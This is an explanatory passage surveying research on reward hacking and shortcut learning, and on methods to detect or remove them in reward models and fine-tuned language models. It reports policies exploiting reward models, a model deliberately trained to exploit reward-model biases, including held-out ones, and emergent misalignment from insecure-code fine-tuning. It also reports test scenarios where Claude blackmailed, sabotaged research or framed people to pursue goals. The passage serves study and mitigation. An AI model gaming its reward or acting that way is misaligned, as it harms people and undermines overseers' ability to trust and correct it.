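Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show a successful correction by this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own new tests. Another twelve reported that the policy's answers improved but did not sufficiently track the other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the policy's quality changed. Many of these corrections may have worked, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

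### Retraining against discovered exploits

A developer could instead wait for a policy to exploit the reward model, then add training pairs that penalize those exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that wrote replies to patients in counselling conversations. The original reward model was trained on about 30,000 preference pairs based on psychologists' annotations. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once.

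The researchers made about 15,000 new pairs from the policy's answers. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the discovered exploits and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one exploit. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so the problem could not be detected from test accuracy.

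This was a single round of retraining on one task. Choosing preferred replies partly by the original model's scores may also have preserved some of its other biases. More rounds or better pairs might improve the results, but each round would require retraining both models.

Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward during policy training instead. Every five steps, a language model examines 32 recent answers and can write one new penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. Another model checks every answer for the penalized behaviours, and each one it finds lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. The method drops a penalty once the policy stops showing the behaviour it targets.

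With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 for the original reward model alone. The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the method also scored higher with a different judge, at 4.06 compared with 3.54. In a creative writing task, the penalties raised the final benchmark score from 54.8 to 60.5. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story the policy wrote contained the word "galactic".

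The method also helped when the researchers used it with the retrained reward model. But it can work only after an exploit appears in the policy's answers, and only if the language model flags the behaviour as a problem.

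## Shortcuts that no one has named in advance

These remedies require a developer to supply a label for the shortcut, training examples where it fails, or a statement of what the model should base its output on. Developers can do this for shortcuts such as backgrounds in bird photos or the length of a chatbot's answers. If a model learns a goal that nobody suspects, developers have no label for it and know of no examples where it fails, and a statement of what the model should use may not rule it out.

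Suppose a reward model learns to favour the answer that judges would approve of instead of the most accurate one. The two differ when a false answer is convincing enough to fool the judges. Nobody has marked the pairs where this happens, so a developer cannot balance them. Upweighting them would also do harm, because the convincing false answer is labelled as the winner.

### Two explanations of the same data

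Inputs and labels alone cannot reveal which feature is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two features, here the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, which each indicate one of two labels. The data contain four kinds of examples:

| Shape indicates the label | Colour indicates the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
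| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Shape is therefore right 75% of the time and colour 85%. Half of the data come from source A and half from source B, but nobody recorded which examples came from where. Two different processes could have produced exactly these data:

| | Shape right, source A | Shape right, source B | Colour right, source A | Colour right, source B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
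| Shape is the core feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The core feature is equally reliable in both sources, while the shortcut's reliability varies. Mixing the sources removes this difference, and more data from the same mixture cannot restore it. Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a shortcut is related to the label, some other process generates the same data but has part of that shortcut among its core features. *Peel, Don't Whack* shows a related result: any classifier's accuracies on the exceptions under two such explanations of the data add up to 100%, so a classifier that does well under one must do badly under the other.

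Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each process and tested several methods after making the shortcut right only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariance penalty with known sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

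EIIL's results reversed when the core feature changed. Like other methods built on a first model, EIIL assumes that this model relies mainly on the shortcut. If the first model relies on colour, its errors are the 15% of examples where colour predicts the wrong label. Giving each of those more than 5.7 times the weight of the other examples makes colour predict the wrong label more often than the right one. This helps if colour is the shortcut but harms performance if colour is the core feature.

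Knowing the sources solved the problem in this experiment. When a developer does not know them, other information may help, such as the date or location of each example. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses it to divide the data into environments. It looks for the division that maximizes the penalty

$$\sum_k \left[\mathcal{R}_k(f) - \mathcal{R}_k(f_k)\right]$$

and for features that keep this penalty small. Here *f* is one classifier for all the data, $f_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment *k* using the same features, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ is that environment's contribution to the average loss. If shape is the core feature and ZIN recovers the two sources, the penalty is about 0.01 for a classifier based on colour and zero for one based on shape. A large enough weight on the penalty then favours shape. ZIN did about as well as training with known sources, but it needs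 extra information that tracks changes in the shortcut's reliability. A shortcut that works equally well at every date and place would escape it.

### Some group always has zero accuracy

Only a perfect classifier could be accurate on every possible group because, as Jain and colleagues point out, the errors of any other classifier form a group with zero accuracy. Developers therefore cannot realistically avoid naming shortcuts by aiming for accuracy on every group.

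This is a weaker objection than the one from Lin and colleagues, because a set of unrelated mistakes is not evidence of a shortcut. Jain and colleagues reply that the groups people care about have some structure, which a method such as AUTO-D3M can exploit. Such a method can still miss a shortcut that does not fit the assumed structure. AUTO-D3M also looks for groups in validation data, so it would find little if the shortcut never failed there.

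### When the proxy never fails in training

Reweighting has nothing to work with if the proxy and the intended goal agree in every training example. Suppose that both a classifier based on shape and one based on colour fit all the labels with zero loss. The weighted loss

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

is then zero for both, whatever the weights. Removing examples doesn't help either. The choice between the two classifiers depends on the network and how it learns.

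In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied which cues networks rely on when several predict the label equally well. They trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated the correct label out of three. They then tested the networks on new combinations, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer followed colour almost every time. A third network relied mostly on colour but also used some of the other cues. These results changed little across ten random starting points. When colour no longer indicated the label in training, the networks relied on size instead.

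Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks prefer cues with a short description because many more parameter settings produce a classifier based on a simple cue than on a complex one. This could help developers guess which shortcut a network will learn. But the order of preference may not carry over to other settings. For example, Brown and Young's maze agents usually relied on shape more than colour.

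Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photos of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all indicated the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, but none of the three cues fully explained their accuracy on the combinations seen in training. The researchers suspect the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

A developer can edit examples to create the missing exceptions to the shortcut, but must know what to change or what to preserve. A reward model that favours whatever judges approve of is a harder case. If the judges supply all the labels, approval matches the label in every pair, and only better judgements could separate approval from accuracy.

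### Naming the intended qualities instead

The main reply to this argument is that developers don't have to name the shortcut. Edits that flip an example's label weaken even cues that the editor never noticed. Crome has a language model list the qualities that matter in an answer, rather than the shortcuts to avoid.

This moves the difficulty to the list of qualities and the judgement behind it. If the language model mistakes a confident false answer for an accurate one, its new pairs will reward the same error. An incomplete list can also do harm, since Joshi and He found that editing only some core features can teach a model to neglect the others. The approach works best when people can say what they want and recognize it reliably, even if they cannot predict what a model will learn instead.

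### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Another reply is that software can suggest the names. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, built a tool that looks for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images:

1. GPT-4 lists objects and backgrounds that often appear with a target object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks a large set of images by how clearly each of these cues appears.
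3. The tool asks the model whether the target is present, using the images with the highest and lowest scores.
4. It reports the cue that makes the largest difference.

On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognized objects 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. It reported objects that weren't there in 11.2% of images with the cue and 1.4% of images without it. These figures are for the strongest of up to 32 candidate cues for each object, so a typical cue will matter less.

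Hosseini and colleagues designed SpurLens to find strong cues reliably rather than to find every cue. It discards candidates that the detector would struggle with, such as sunlight, and needs a dataset in which the target appears both with and without each cue. Even when the researchers named the strongest cue in the prompt, the accuracy gap for Llama 3.2 on another image set fell only from 10.4 to 9.6 points.

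*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searches for shortcuts in reward models. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests attributes that might raise the score. Other language models then add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without it. The search keeps the most promising attributes and tries variations on them.

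The researchers applied this to a leading model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, using prompts on 20 topics. Of the 17 biases in the final test, 10 held up. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it after a typo in a sampled answer led to tests of spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. A more worrying lead, which came from another bias, was that adding plausible false details to answers about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with the added details only 16% of the time.

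This is good evidence that a search can find shortcuts nobody would have thought to list. The search can only find biases that a language model can describe and edit, and that the judge doesn't share. The results also depend on the choice of prompts, since the reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts. Some findings depend on the judge's preferences too. One of the ten confirmed biases was suggesting a mental health professional to a user whose belief in a conspiracy theory was causing distress, which many people would consider good advice.

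### Removing a shortcut without naming it

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method that needs neither a name nor exceptions. It is called GRASP, and it changes the training updates instead of the data. It applies to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a language model by training small matrices that adjust its weights:

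1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each weight matrix that LoRA adjusts, find the direction of the largest change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing the part of every update that lies along that direction.

The idea is that a shortcut such as a malicious tone pushes the model in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes it in many directions. The method also assumes that the shortcut surprises the pretrained model, which makes its push stronger than the task's. With enough data, the overlap between the direction GRASP finds and the shortcut's true direction is at least about

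$$1 - \frac{2m}{s\sqrt{r}}$$

where *s* is the strength of the shortcut's push, *m* the strength of the task's, and *r* the number of distinct parts in the task. If the shortcut's push is five times as strong and the task has 16 parts, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the two are equally strong and the task has four parts, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

The table shows how often fine-tuned models gave the unwanted kind of answer on subjects unrelated to their training.

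| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Mostly right-leaning posts about finance | Right-leaning | 47.3% | 39.7% |

Excluding incoherent answers lowers the 59.1% figure to 4.0%. The model trained on insecure code kept almost all of the skill it was meant to learn. In the finance test, the rate was 33.6% before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift.

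The insecure code result is relevant to cases where a proxy never fails. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, every example in that dataset carried the same malicious persona, so reweighting would have had no examples without it to upweight. GRASP gets its extra information from the pretrained model, which assigns low probability to code coming from someone hiding vulnerabilities. This is consistent with the result of Lin and colleagues, which allows for success with additional assumptions.

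The researchers chose datasets where their assumptions were plausible, and they already knew which side effect to measure. If the task is simple, the strongest direction may be the skill the developer wants, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the directions before removing them. A goal that matches what the pretrained model already predicts might not stand out.

### When many shortcuts serve one goal

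So far, each shortcut has been a separate habit. A model could instead learn one broad goal that produces many habits, including some that never appeared in training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues deliberately built such a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), following an earlier design by Marks and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One supposed bias is that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

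The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that exploited as many of 46 biases as possible. They held out five others by removing every training example to which any of those five applied. After DPO, the model exploited both the trained and the held-out biases more often. It had apparently learned something like "do what reward models favour" and applied this to biases it had only read about. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers did not make the model exploit the held-out biases more often.

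If a model has such a goal, correcting its known habits one by one may leave the goal in place. The experiment does not test this, because nobody tried to remove some of the habits and then checked whether the others remained. It also doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a goal, since the documents given to the model described every bias, including the held-out ones.

A broad goal can leave traces that a search could find. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely. It found words such as "chocolate" in the model from Marks and colleagues. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found colour words, which match a held-out bias about answers in Spanish. A person still has to interpret these lists.

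*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from the training of commercial models. The researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to pursue its assigned goal in fictional test scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount in tokens | Misbehaviour |
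|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Another model was trained on advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion. This data resembled the test much less, yet it worked as well on the test with far less text, and the model trained on it did best in the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even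 though the stories were not about blackmail.

Training on scenarios like the test is similar to adding counterfactual examples for one known shortcut. The advice data are closer to a statement of what should count, and they improved behaviour that nobody had targeted by more. The comparison is loose, because Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, not to a hidden goal. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training environments encourage it. Still, their results show a danger in treating only known failures. A model trained on cases like the test can pass it while misbehaving elsewhere, so the test is then much less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

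### The case for treating known shortcuts

Defenders of these remedies can accept most of this but still argue that many harmful shortcuts are simple and recur. Networks tend to rely on backgrounds, colours and hospital markings in images, and reward models tend to rely on length and formatting. Developers know to look for these, and tools such as UNMASK can find more. A pneumonia classifier that no longer relies on a hospital's metal tokens is more useful at a new hospital, even if it has learned other shortcuts.

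A developer may not need to find every shortcut. In the linear model from *Peel, Don't Whack*, the core feature only has to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. Treating some shortcuts seems to protect against others in some settings but not all. When Chua and colleagues trained a language model to ignore a user's suggested answer, other biases also became weaker. But in an image experiment in *Peel, Don't Whack*, treating four of eight shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

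Even a shortcut with a name can be hard to remove. Fein and colleagues tried to stop five reward models from agreeing with users by removing the direction in each model's internal representation that corresponds to agreement. They measured how often a user's wrong suggestion changed a correct preference. Across four sets of questions, the rate fell significantly in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and question set and rose significantly in one, from 75.6% to 88.7%.
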